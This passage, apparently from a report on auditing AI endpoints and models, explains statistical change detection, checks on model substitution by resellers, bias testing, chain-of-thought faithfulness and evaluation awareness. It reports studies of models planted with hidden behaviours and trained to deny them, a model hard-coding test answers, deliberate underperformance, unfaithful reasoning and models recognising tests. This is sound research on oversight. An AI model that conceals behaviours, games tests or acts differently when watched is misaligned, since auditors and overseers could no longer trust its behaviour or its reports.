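Suppose two old answers match in 12 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also match in 12, and an old answer matches a new one in only 9. Adding the first two averages and subtracting twice the third gives 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. Statisticians call this measure the maximum mean discrepancy.

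Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They quantized some, storing the weights with fewer digits so that the models cost less to run. They watermarked others, adding a hidden statistical pattern to the choice of words. With a 5 percent limit on false alarms, the test typically detected the alteration 77 percent of the time. It detected the alteration much less often when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

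They also trained one model further on programming exercises, then tested it on the Wikipedia passages. The test detected the training more than half the time, even after only 42 small updates to the weights. Further training on one subject can therefore change a model's answers on others, which suggests that an auditor may be able to use a much simpler prompt.

### Tracking log probabilities

In logprob tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues proposed in 2025, the auditor sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers that supply these return between 5 and 20. One request therefore gives the auditor part of the model's probability distribution, instead of the single random draw that an ordinary answer gives.

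Checking whether the numbers are identical from one day to the next does not work, because server load and hardware make them fluctuate. When the researchers sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks, each token's log probability wandered around an average. They therefore compare averages, in four steps:

1. Send the prompt ten times in each period and record the log probabilities.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
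3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.

In symbols, the statistic is

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *n* is the number of different tokens seen, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the first and second periods. Suppose the model's three likeliest replies to "x" have averages of −0.70, −1.20 and −2.50 in March, and −0.75, −1.10 and −2.65 in April. The differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so *S* is 0.10. A permutation test then shows whether 0.10 is large compared with the usual fluctuations. On a steady endpoint it might be strong evidence of a change, while on a noisy one it might mean nothing.

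To measure how small a change each method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It produces 58 altered versions of a model by training it further on 1 to 512 conversations, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models and compared logprob tracking with model equality testing and with a repeated benchmark of 100 algebra questions.

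They summarised the results as an AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of real changes that a method catches against its false alarm rate, as the auditor lowers the threshold for an alarm. The AUC is also the probability that the method gives a higher score to a random test in which the model had changed than to a random test in which it had not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

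Logprob tracking had an AUC of 0.915, meaning it ranked a changed model above an unchanged one about 11 times in 12. The algebra benchmark scored 0.878 and model equality testing 0.670. These figures are not the share of changes detected, which depends on the auditor's threshold. They depend on TinyChange's mixture of large and tiny changes, which may differ from that of real updates.

The confidence intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra benchmark overlap widely, so the difference in accuracy between them could be due to chance, but logprob tracking costs much less. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with logprob tracking, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the algebra questions. These prices cover one response to each prompt per hour, so collecting ten new responses to each prompt takes ten hours.

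All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of further training that takes less compute than ordinary training and alters the weights much less. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step.

### Why nearly tied tokens are so sensitive

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues sent requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered (23 percent) returned them. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues therefore published B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method that needs only the output tokens.

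B3IT depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a score. If the best two candidates are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by *d*, the model picks the leader with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*))

where *T* is the temperature. Dividing by a very small *T* turns a tiny difference in scores into a huge one. The table shows the effect of a change that moves the leader's score up by 0.001.

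| Gap between the top two scores | Leader's probability at *T* = 1 | Leader's probability at *T* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 50.025% | 99.995% |
| 2 | 88.08% | Almost 100% |
| 2.001 | 88.09% | Almost 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the auditor would need millions of answers to notice either change. At a very low temperature, a change that breaks a tie is obvious after a few answers, because the model stops alternating between two tokens. But if one token already had a clear lead, the model picks it every time before and after the change, and the auditor learns nothing. Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any small change if there is a tie, and shrinks to zero if there is not.

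They call a prompt that produces such a tie a border input. Exact ties should almost never occur, since a score can take any value. But computers round the scores, and small variations in hardware and server load can tip a near-tie either way. The researchers tried up to 2,000 one-token prompts on each of 131 endpoints and found border inputs on about three quarters of them.

To set up B3IT, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. The auditor then sends five of them 50 times each and records how often each token appears. To check for a change, the auditor sends the same five prompts three times each and compares the new answers with the record.

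### Separating a change from bad luck

The simplest rule, raising an alarm whenever a token from the record fails to appear, would often produce false alarms. Suppose two tokens are tied, so that each appears half the time. Three new answers have a 1/8 chance of all being the first token and a 1/8 chance of all being the second, so one of the tokens will be missing 25 percent of the time even though the model has not changed. With five such prompts, at least one would be missing a token in about 76 percent of checks.

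B3IT avoids most of these false alarms by averaging over the prompts. For each prompt, it computes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. If the old shares were 50 and 50 percent, the distance is about 0.17 when the three new answers split two to one and 0.5 when they are all the same. The average over five prompts can reach 0.5 by chance only if each prompt gives three identical answers, which happens about once in a thousand checks (0.25^5).

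When they monitored live endpoints, the researchers also required a change to last. The average had to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This makes false alarms from chance alone very unlikely, but B3IT misses any change that a provider reverses within four days. An auditor who wanted to catch a short-lived prompt change like Grok's would need more answers per check and a shorter waiting period.

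On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of about 0.9 at $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, the best of the other black-box methods, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

| Method | What the auditor collects | Access needed | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra benchmark | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | Black-box | 0.878 | $332 |
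| Model equality testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens to 25 prompts | Black-box | 0.670 | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | Log probabilities for one token | Grey-box | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | One token, three times, for each of 5 prompts | Black-box | About 0.9 | $2.20 |

The B3IT figure comes from the later experiment, so small differences between it and the others mean little. B3IT's cost is for 15 requests an hour, compared with one for logprob tracking. Each request costs about the same, so sending "x" 15 times an hour would cost about as much as B3IT.

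### What the monitors found

Chauvin and colleagues (2025) sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They compared each day's 24 responses with the next 24 and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of these appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower.

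A change counted only if the statistic *S* was at least 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1 means that the probabilities of the returned tokens had typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. This strict threshold filtered out most noise, but it would also have excluded many of the tiny changes that the method could detect in the laboratory. The endpoints therefore probably changed more often than the count indicates.

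Of the 37 changes, 34 were to models whose weights anyone can download. The outputs of such a model can change even though its published weights do not, because any company can host it and choose its own hardware, software and degree of compression. The researchers found nine changes on 14 endpoints at Fireworks, a hosting company, and none on 19 OpenAI endpoints.

B3IT checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and flagged eight. One alarm matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, another hosting company. On 29 January, Together had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. A developer who had not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name and received answers from the new one. Two other alarms, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, involved a DeepSeek model that Together had replaced a few days earlier, so those companies may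 have made the same swap.

Eight changes in 23 days on 53 endpoints works out to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. This difference does not show that changes became more common, because the later study concentrated on the cheapest endpoints and used a different threshold.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a third monitor, which uses longer answers and a test that the auditor can check after every round. The monitor sends an endpoint 800 short requests, usually every few hours. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the new answers are from the first set. As in the betting tests, evidence accumulates over the rounds until it is strong enough to trigger an alarm. The latest answers then become the new baseline.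 Because this monitor uses the same prompts for every model, it can continue straight after an alarm, while a B3IT auditor may have to look for new border inputs.

In controlled trials, Leshin and colleagues replaced a model with one from another family, upgraded it, quantized it, or changed the software that ran it. The monitor detected each of these changes in the next round. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, detection took 18 rounds. They also monitored one open model, Kimi K2, at several companies in November 2025. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, never triggered an alarm, while DeepInfra's triggered one in nearly every round. A customer who gets alarms that often learns that the endpoint is unstable, but has little idea of when anything important happened.

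### Checking an endpoint against a known model

An endpoint may have served the wrong model from the start, which comparing it with its own past cannot reveal. If the developer has published the model's weights, the auditor can compare the endpoint with a genuine copy instead. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints this way, all of which the nine companies running them said served Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the published weights.

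Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any technique that would alter the answers. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The team did the work at Stanford and did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

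*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test that is harder for a provider to recognise, because it uses ordinary user questions and sends each one to the endpoint only once. The auditor sends 100 questions to the endpoint and also puts each question 100 times to a genuine copy of the model. Software scores each answer by how far down its words tend to be in the genuine model's list of likely tokens, then ranks the endpoint's answer among the 100 genuine answers to the same question.

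If the endpoint runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in that ranking. Over 100 questions, about ten answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If 30 fall in the top tenth, the endpoint is producing unlikely words too often and is probably not running the genuine model. A standard statistical test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that send only some requests to the wrong model. They varied the share of these requests from none to all and averaged the detection rates. The average was 86 to 90 percent for hidden system prompts that disabled a model's safety training, 39 to 64 percent for models compressed to 4 bits per weight, and only 5 to 13 percent for 8-bit versions. That last range is barely better than the 5 percent that false alarms alone would produce, so an endpoint that passes the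 test could still be running a lightly compressed model.

This test requires a copy of the weights, so it cannot check a reseller's claim to offer a closed model such as GPT or Claude. Resellers have a strong motive to cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that advertised GPT-5 at OpenAI's full price but returned answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs far less to run.

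*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer's own endpoint as the reference in most cases. Its method relies on models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number from a list, one model may favour 7 and another 4. The auditor puts five such questions to the official endpoint 1,000 times each and saves the counts of each answer. To check a reseller, the auditor puts each question to its endpoint 50 times, compares the two sets of counts with a chi-squared test, and combines the five results into one *p*-value.

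The researchers studied four models closely. For these, the saved reference cost 6 to 96 cents to collect, and each later audit of 250 requests cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. They tested the method on all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 recent models as another. Averaged over the honest and dishonest cases, it was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time for each of the four models.

However, an honest reseller can fail this test. Miao and colleagues kept the correct model but changed its instructions or settings. Asking for lowercase answers or a particular file format led the test to flag DeepSeek's model in at least 99 percent of audits. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, minor changes led to a false accusation at most 31 percent of the time. The saved counts can also go out of date. If the developer updates its model after the auditor has collected them, a reseller that passes on the new version will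 appear to be cheating. The auditor should therefore repeat the questions on the official endpoint before accusing anyone.

An auditor can also identify a model without first guessing which one it is. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes building a collection of one-token answers from 165 models for less than $35. With the full set of questions, the method can be tuned so that it wrongly accepts 7.3 percent of impostors and wrongly rejects the same share of genuine models. This makes it useful for deciding which endpoints to investigate, but the error rate is too high to justify a public accusation.

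### Limits of change detection

Auditors usually have no way to check whether an alarm is right. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) asked some of the companies about the changes they suspected. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The Together AI changelog is one of the few confirmations. Another came from Parasail, which told Leshin and colleagues that an alarm in December 2025 coincided with a switch to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

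Missed changes are even harder to count, because nobody outside a company knows how many changes it made. The AUC figures come from changes the researchers made themselves, mostly to small open models. The figures show which method is more sensitive, but not what share of real updates it would catch.

Providers also control what auditors can collect. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although its own interface still accepted them. If every request produced 16 tokens, a year of logprob tracking would cost about $1.70 instead of $0.14. This is still cheap, but a minimum of several hundred tokens would remove most of the method's advantage. Some endpoints also hide the model's reasoning, which comes before the visible answer, so auditors cannot see the first token. For this reason,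 B3IT could not work on two of the 131 endpoints examined.

A single short prompt also cannot reveal every kind of change. A provider could shorten answers at busy times without altering the first token. It could add a separate filter that blocks questions about one politician, and the reply to "x" would stay the same. Hourly checks would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault while it affected few requests.

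Even a correct alarm does not show what changed or whether it matters. A new chip, a new system prompt and a new model can all move the same statistic. When Zhu and colleagues checked a Mistral model on one hosting service, model equality testing flagged it every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and once they put it back, the difference largely disappeared. In Gao and colleagues' audit, endpoints whose answers differed more also tended to differ more in how well they solved programming tasks, but the relationship was moderate.

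After an alarm, the auditor therefore needs a slower test of the behaviour that users care about. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple one for systems that can answer a request, decline it or pass it to a person. The auditor puts a fixed set of requests to the old and new versions and calculates the share whose outcome differs:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the old version's outcome for request *x*, and *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) is the new version's. If the bank puts 300 questions to its chatbot and 12 get a different outcome from last month, *D* is 4 percent, and staff can read those 12 cases. Some may be improvements, such as a question about fees that the chatbot used to refuse and now answers. Others may differ only because the chatbot's answers vary at random, so the bank should know how many outcomes usually differ between two ordinary weeks. *D* would not rise if the chatbot still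 answered the question about fees but gave the wrong amount, so the bank also has to check the answers for accuracy.

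## What outputs reveal about how a model works

The most ambitious claim for output audits is that asking a system enough questions will show how it works, not only how it behaves. Liu and Yang's *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for this claim. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare after six months, using 25 facts such as age and blood pressure. They made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each, for example by lowering the predicted risk for one group of patients or reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times. It could only invent patients and read the copy's predictions for them, yet it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the copy with the smallest reversed effect.

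GPT-6 Astra also wrote formulas to reproduce the models' predictions. On average, these captured 97.6 percent of the variation. For two neural networks, Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights, which improved the fit only from 94.7 to 95.1 percent.

The task was easier than most audits. The prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a script Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed, mostly because the feature was real but too small to count as a flaw.

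The results still show that queries alone can reveal a great deal about what a model computes, but they don't show how the model computes it. Each formula was a long sum, typically of 128 terms, that closely matched a model's predictions. Some of the audited models were neural networks, and others were collections of decision trees, which sort patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. Neither kind contains anything like the formula.

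### Different processes with the same outputs

Two programs can give identical answers to every possible question and still work differently. One bank chatbot might calculate an overdraft fee by multiplying the number of days by £5, while another looks up the same fee in a list. The difference matters to the bank's engineers, because if the fee goes up they have to change one number in the first chatbot and every entry in the second.

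For an auditor, the bigger problem is that two programs can agree on every question in the test and disagree elsewhere. Suppose the auditor asks about overdrafts of one, two and three days and gets answers of £5, £10 and £15. If *x* is the number of days, the rule 5*x* fits all three answers. So does

5*x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

because the added part is zero when *x* is 1, 2 or 3. For a four-day overdraft, however, the first rule gives £20 and the second gives £26. For ten days they give £50 and £554. Asking about a fourth day would rule out one of these formulas, but multiplying the added part by (*x* − 4) produces another that agrees with 5*x* on all four days.

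A model can learn odd rules from its training data, and an auditor may miss them because it is impossible to test every input. Even if each of the 25 facts about a stroke patient had been a yes or no, there would have been more than 33 million possible patients. A chatbot has far more possible inputs because it accepts any text.

Random sampling can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for questions from the same source as the sample. An auditor who cares only about outputs may therefore still want to know the mechanism. For example, an auditor who can see that a program calculates an overdraft fee by multiplying the days by five can work out the fee for 400 days without testing that case.

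### Changing one detail at a time

Outputs can be good evidence about causes, because the auditor controls the inputs. In a paired-prompt test, the auditor sends two requests that differ in only one detail. Suppose a company uses a language model to decide which job applicants to interview. An auditor collects 400 CVs and makes two copies of each, identical except that one has the name Daniel Moss and the other Danielle Moss. The table shows invented results.

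| | Danielle gets an interview | Danielle does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Daniel gets an interview** | 180 | 42 |
| **Daniel does not** | 18 | 160 |

Daniel gets an interview 55.5 percent of the time and Danielle 49.5 percent. Both copies got the same result in 340 pairs, so the evidence comes from the other 60, of which 42 favoured Daniel and 18 favoured Danielle. If the name had no effect, the model's random variation could still produce pairs with different results, but about half of them should favour each name. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand.

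Since nothing else differs between the copies, the auditor can conclude that the name influences the decision. A comparison of real applicants could not show this so clearly, because real men and women also differ in their careers. The result applies to these CVs and this version of the model. An average can also hide opposite effects. If the model favoured Daniel for engineering jobs and Danielle for nursing jobs, the two effects could cancel out and the average would show no difference.

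The test does not show how the name affects the rating. The model may have learned from past hiring decisions to prefer men. It may associate women's names with career breaks and rate those CVs lower as a result. A recruiter may have put an instruction in the system prompt, or a separate program may filter the CVs before the model processes them. These causes could all produce the same split, but they need different remedies.

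Testing more pairs of CVs can narrow the list of explanations. If the gap disappears when both CVs state that the applicant has worked without a break since university, the explanation about career breaks becomes more likely. If the gap remains, the auditor can try other names, or remove the name and mention a women's football team instead.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of investigation. Their software collects 30 responses to each of many prompts and looks for surprising behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. A complete investigation costs one or two dollars.

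In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 misread code that picks a random number. The code could return anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the software renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered it.

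The experiments show that the names caused the mistake, so a programmer can avoid it. They don't show how Gemma computed its answer from the names, so Karvonen and colleagues describe their explanations as claims about behaviour rather than internal computation.

Access to the model's internals might not have helped. The researchers gave AI agents a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. None of the tools improved the predictions. They usually picked up both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. The link appeared in one tool's output for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour. But the agents could only read the activations, and altering them is a more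 direct test of what an internal feature does.

### A change of habit that looked like lost ability

A July 2023 study shows how easily people can misread a change in outputs. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 by asking each whether 500 numbers were prime and telling it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

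The June version of GPT-4's score of 2.4 percent is suspicious, because tossing a coin would give about 50 percent. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains the score. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks and one that always answered "not prime" would get none. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the March and June versions on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was not. In their view, both versions were equally bad at the task and differed only in which answer they usually guessed.

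A model's capabilities are distinct from its behaviour. It acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat for the largest models. Later training is much cheaper and happens regularly. It can change how the model responds to a prompt, including whether the model uses a capability it still has.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers to their test. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in 2024, as Price (2024) noted in *Journal Article*. In the revised version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The June version classed 98.7 percent of all the numbers as non-prime, which guarantees a score of about half. (The text gives this total as 99.7 percent, but the two figures it adds, 49.9 and 48.8, make 98.7.)

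The March score of 84 percent may not reflect real ability, because a simple shortcut could have produced it. Chen and colleagues drew the non-primes at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in 5 or an even digit. A model that classed numbers with those endings as non-prime and all others as prime would score about 84 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30 to prevent such shortcuts. The table compares four strategies with what GPT-4 did.

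| | 500 primes | 500 primes and 500 random non-primes | 500 non-primes with no factor below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "prime" | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always answer "not prime" | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Check the last digit, otherwise answer "prime" | 100% | About 84% | 0% |
| Correctly test every possible factor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 84.0% | Very low |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 51.1% | Very high |

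The match at 84 percent does not prove that GPT-4 used the last digit, since mixing real division with guesswork could give the same score. Chen and colleagues also found that asking for step-by-step working raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 percent, so the working probably helped. By June the request made almost no difference, because GPT-4 had stopped writing out steps and usually gave a one-word answer.

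The first version of the study had a similar problem with code. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, probably because the June version of the model put extra quotation marks around its code. Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code between the marks was correct.

These changes could still cause trouble. A company's software that expected bare code in March might have broken in June, even though GPT-4 could program as well as before. An output audit can show that behaviour has changed, but to call the change a loss of ability, the auditor has to show that the model still fails when the questions and instructions vary.

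### Asking the model to explain itself

An auditor can also ask a model why it gave an answer, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. In March 2023, GPT-4's written reasoning was a poor guide to how it reached its answers. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, GPT-4 listed the primes that might divide the number and stated that none did, without doing the divisions. The answer was right, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that GPT-4 had only pretended to check.

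An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged the hint in less than 20 percent of the cases where they relied on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of its internals showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it led to 4. Models also sometimes make a mistake in their written steps and still reach the right answer, so some of the computation must happen outside those steps.

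*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an objection to the hint tests. A model that doesn't mention a hint may have written an accurate but incomplete account because its computing budget was limited. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but the auditor still doesn't learn about the hint.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. But in every model and dataset tested, the final step from reasoning to answer was less faithful when the model was less certain of the answer. If this also holds for hiring, the reasons a model gives will be least reliable for borderline applicants, who are the most likely to ask for them.

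Visible reasoning is more trustworthy when the model cannot solve the problem without it, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). On easier problems, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing. The range of problems that count as easy is growing quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, says that GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take about six minutes. A model like this could probably screen a CV without using the reasons it writes down.

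Training may make explanations more useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of test they had not been trained on. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. Tests with planted hints can overstate how well a method works. The researchers cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

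For now, an auditor should treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis to test. If the hiring model's stated reason for rejecting Danielle is that she lacks management experience, the auditor can add some to her CV and see whether the decision changes. The auditor can also check whether Daniel got interviews with CVs that showed no management experience.

### How much access an auditor needs

A model's internals can contain information that its outputs don't reveal. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refuses to admit knowing the user's gender. While it refuses, its activations contain strong signals of the correct gender.

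Casper and colleagues therefore argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased. Black-box access also prevents auditors from examining a system's parts separately, so they could not tell whether the hiring model or a filter in front of it had rejected Danielle.

An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input would make a failure more likely, instead of guessing. The auditor can also study the model's internal features, or train it a little further to find out whether it has harmful abilities that it does not normally show. Documents and training data can help the auditor trace a fault to its origin.

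Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum every auditor should have. It protects trade secrets, costs less than other kinds of access, and lets an auditor test situations that have not yet come up.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide what more an auditor needs. The auditor states the claim under test, sets acceptable rates of false alarms and missed faults, and works out what evidence could test the claim within those rates. For the hiring tool, the evidence needed differs from question to question.

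| Question about the hiring tool | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the name affect who gets an interview? | Black-box access |
| Does the name shift the odds even when the decision stays the same? | Grey-box access, to read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" |
| Is the model or a separate filter responsible? | Access to each part separately |
| Could the preference have come from past hiring decisions? | The training data |
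| Did the company know about it? | Internal documents and test results |

If two explanations of how a model works predict the same outputs for every input an auditor can send, more queries will not show which one is correct.

The two sides partly agree. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions, show whether it followed good practice, or supply everything a legal claim may require. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, but ask for deeper access when an audit requires closer scrutiny. They also want auditors to disclose their level of access so that readers can interpret the results. Diakopoulos draws on both papers and concludes that access should match the audit's scope. For example, an auditor needs a model's weights to test whether further training would remove its safeguards.

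Researchers differ on how much access auditors should normally have. Cen and Alur think that access to everything from training data to finished model is often unnecessary, partly because an audit procedure for many systems cannot depend on the details of each one. This argument is especially strong for continuous audits, which have to keep working when the provider replaces the model. For providers who worry about theft, Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

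### A contest between levels of access

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much the extra access helps. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some versions subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

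An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, and software that makes the model continue many pieces of plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |
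| Chat, and software that makes the model write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat, and software that supplies the first words of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat, and one of five tools that read or alter activations | White-box | About 35% on average |

The white-box figure combines four equal groups of models, which the researchers had trained in different ways. The tools raised the success rate from 40 to 47 percent in the easiest group, made almost no difference in another, and lowered it by nearly four points in the other two.

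The favouritism towards Anthropic shows why a black-box tool can work so well. The agent rarely found this favouritism through ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the software made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model made up users who worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to pose as researchers from different companies and compare the answers. It then identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

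White-box tools helped with some behaviours. One group of models had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation. On one of these models, the agent found this scepticism through chat in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a tool that breaks activations down into labelled features, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 successful runs each.

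The contest does not show that auditors can do without white-box access. Many commercial endpoints do not let customers send plain text outside the chat format or supply the start of an answer, so an outside auditor may have only the ordinary chat in the first row. The agent also made poor use of some evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that just returned the answers needed to pass the tests. A white-box tool detected features related to programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have investigated those features.

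The agent also had only to name the behaviour, not explain how the model produced it, and white-box access should matter most for that explanation. Some behaviours may be much harder to find from outside than these 14. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier contest in which black-box access was not enough to identify models deliberately underperforming on tests.

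## Models and providers that behave differently under audit

An output audit relies on the auditor getting answers like those other users get. This can fail if the model responds differently when a request looks like a test, even if nobody intended it to, or if the provider recognises the auditor and serves a better model or a hand-corrected answer. Sending more queries reduces random error but doesn't remove the bias in either case.

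### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model classifies its situation as a test, correctly or not. The term does not imply consciousness. A model's training data includes many descriptions of AI tests, so an invented company or an unusually neat moral dilemma can be enough to trigger this classification.

Fortune (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says Anthropic reported that in about 29 percent of transcripts, the later Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be being tested.

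In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its own tests of unreleased models. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that monitoring models is in some respects getting harder faster than AISI had expected.

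The 96 percent figure comes from one test of one version, so it does not show a rise from 29 percent. It also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If the model considered that it might be in a test during 95 percent of its everyday tasks, that thought would hardly distinguish a test from a normal task. A model that considers this possibility may also behave no differently.

### Voicing suspicion and acting on it

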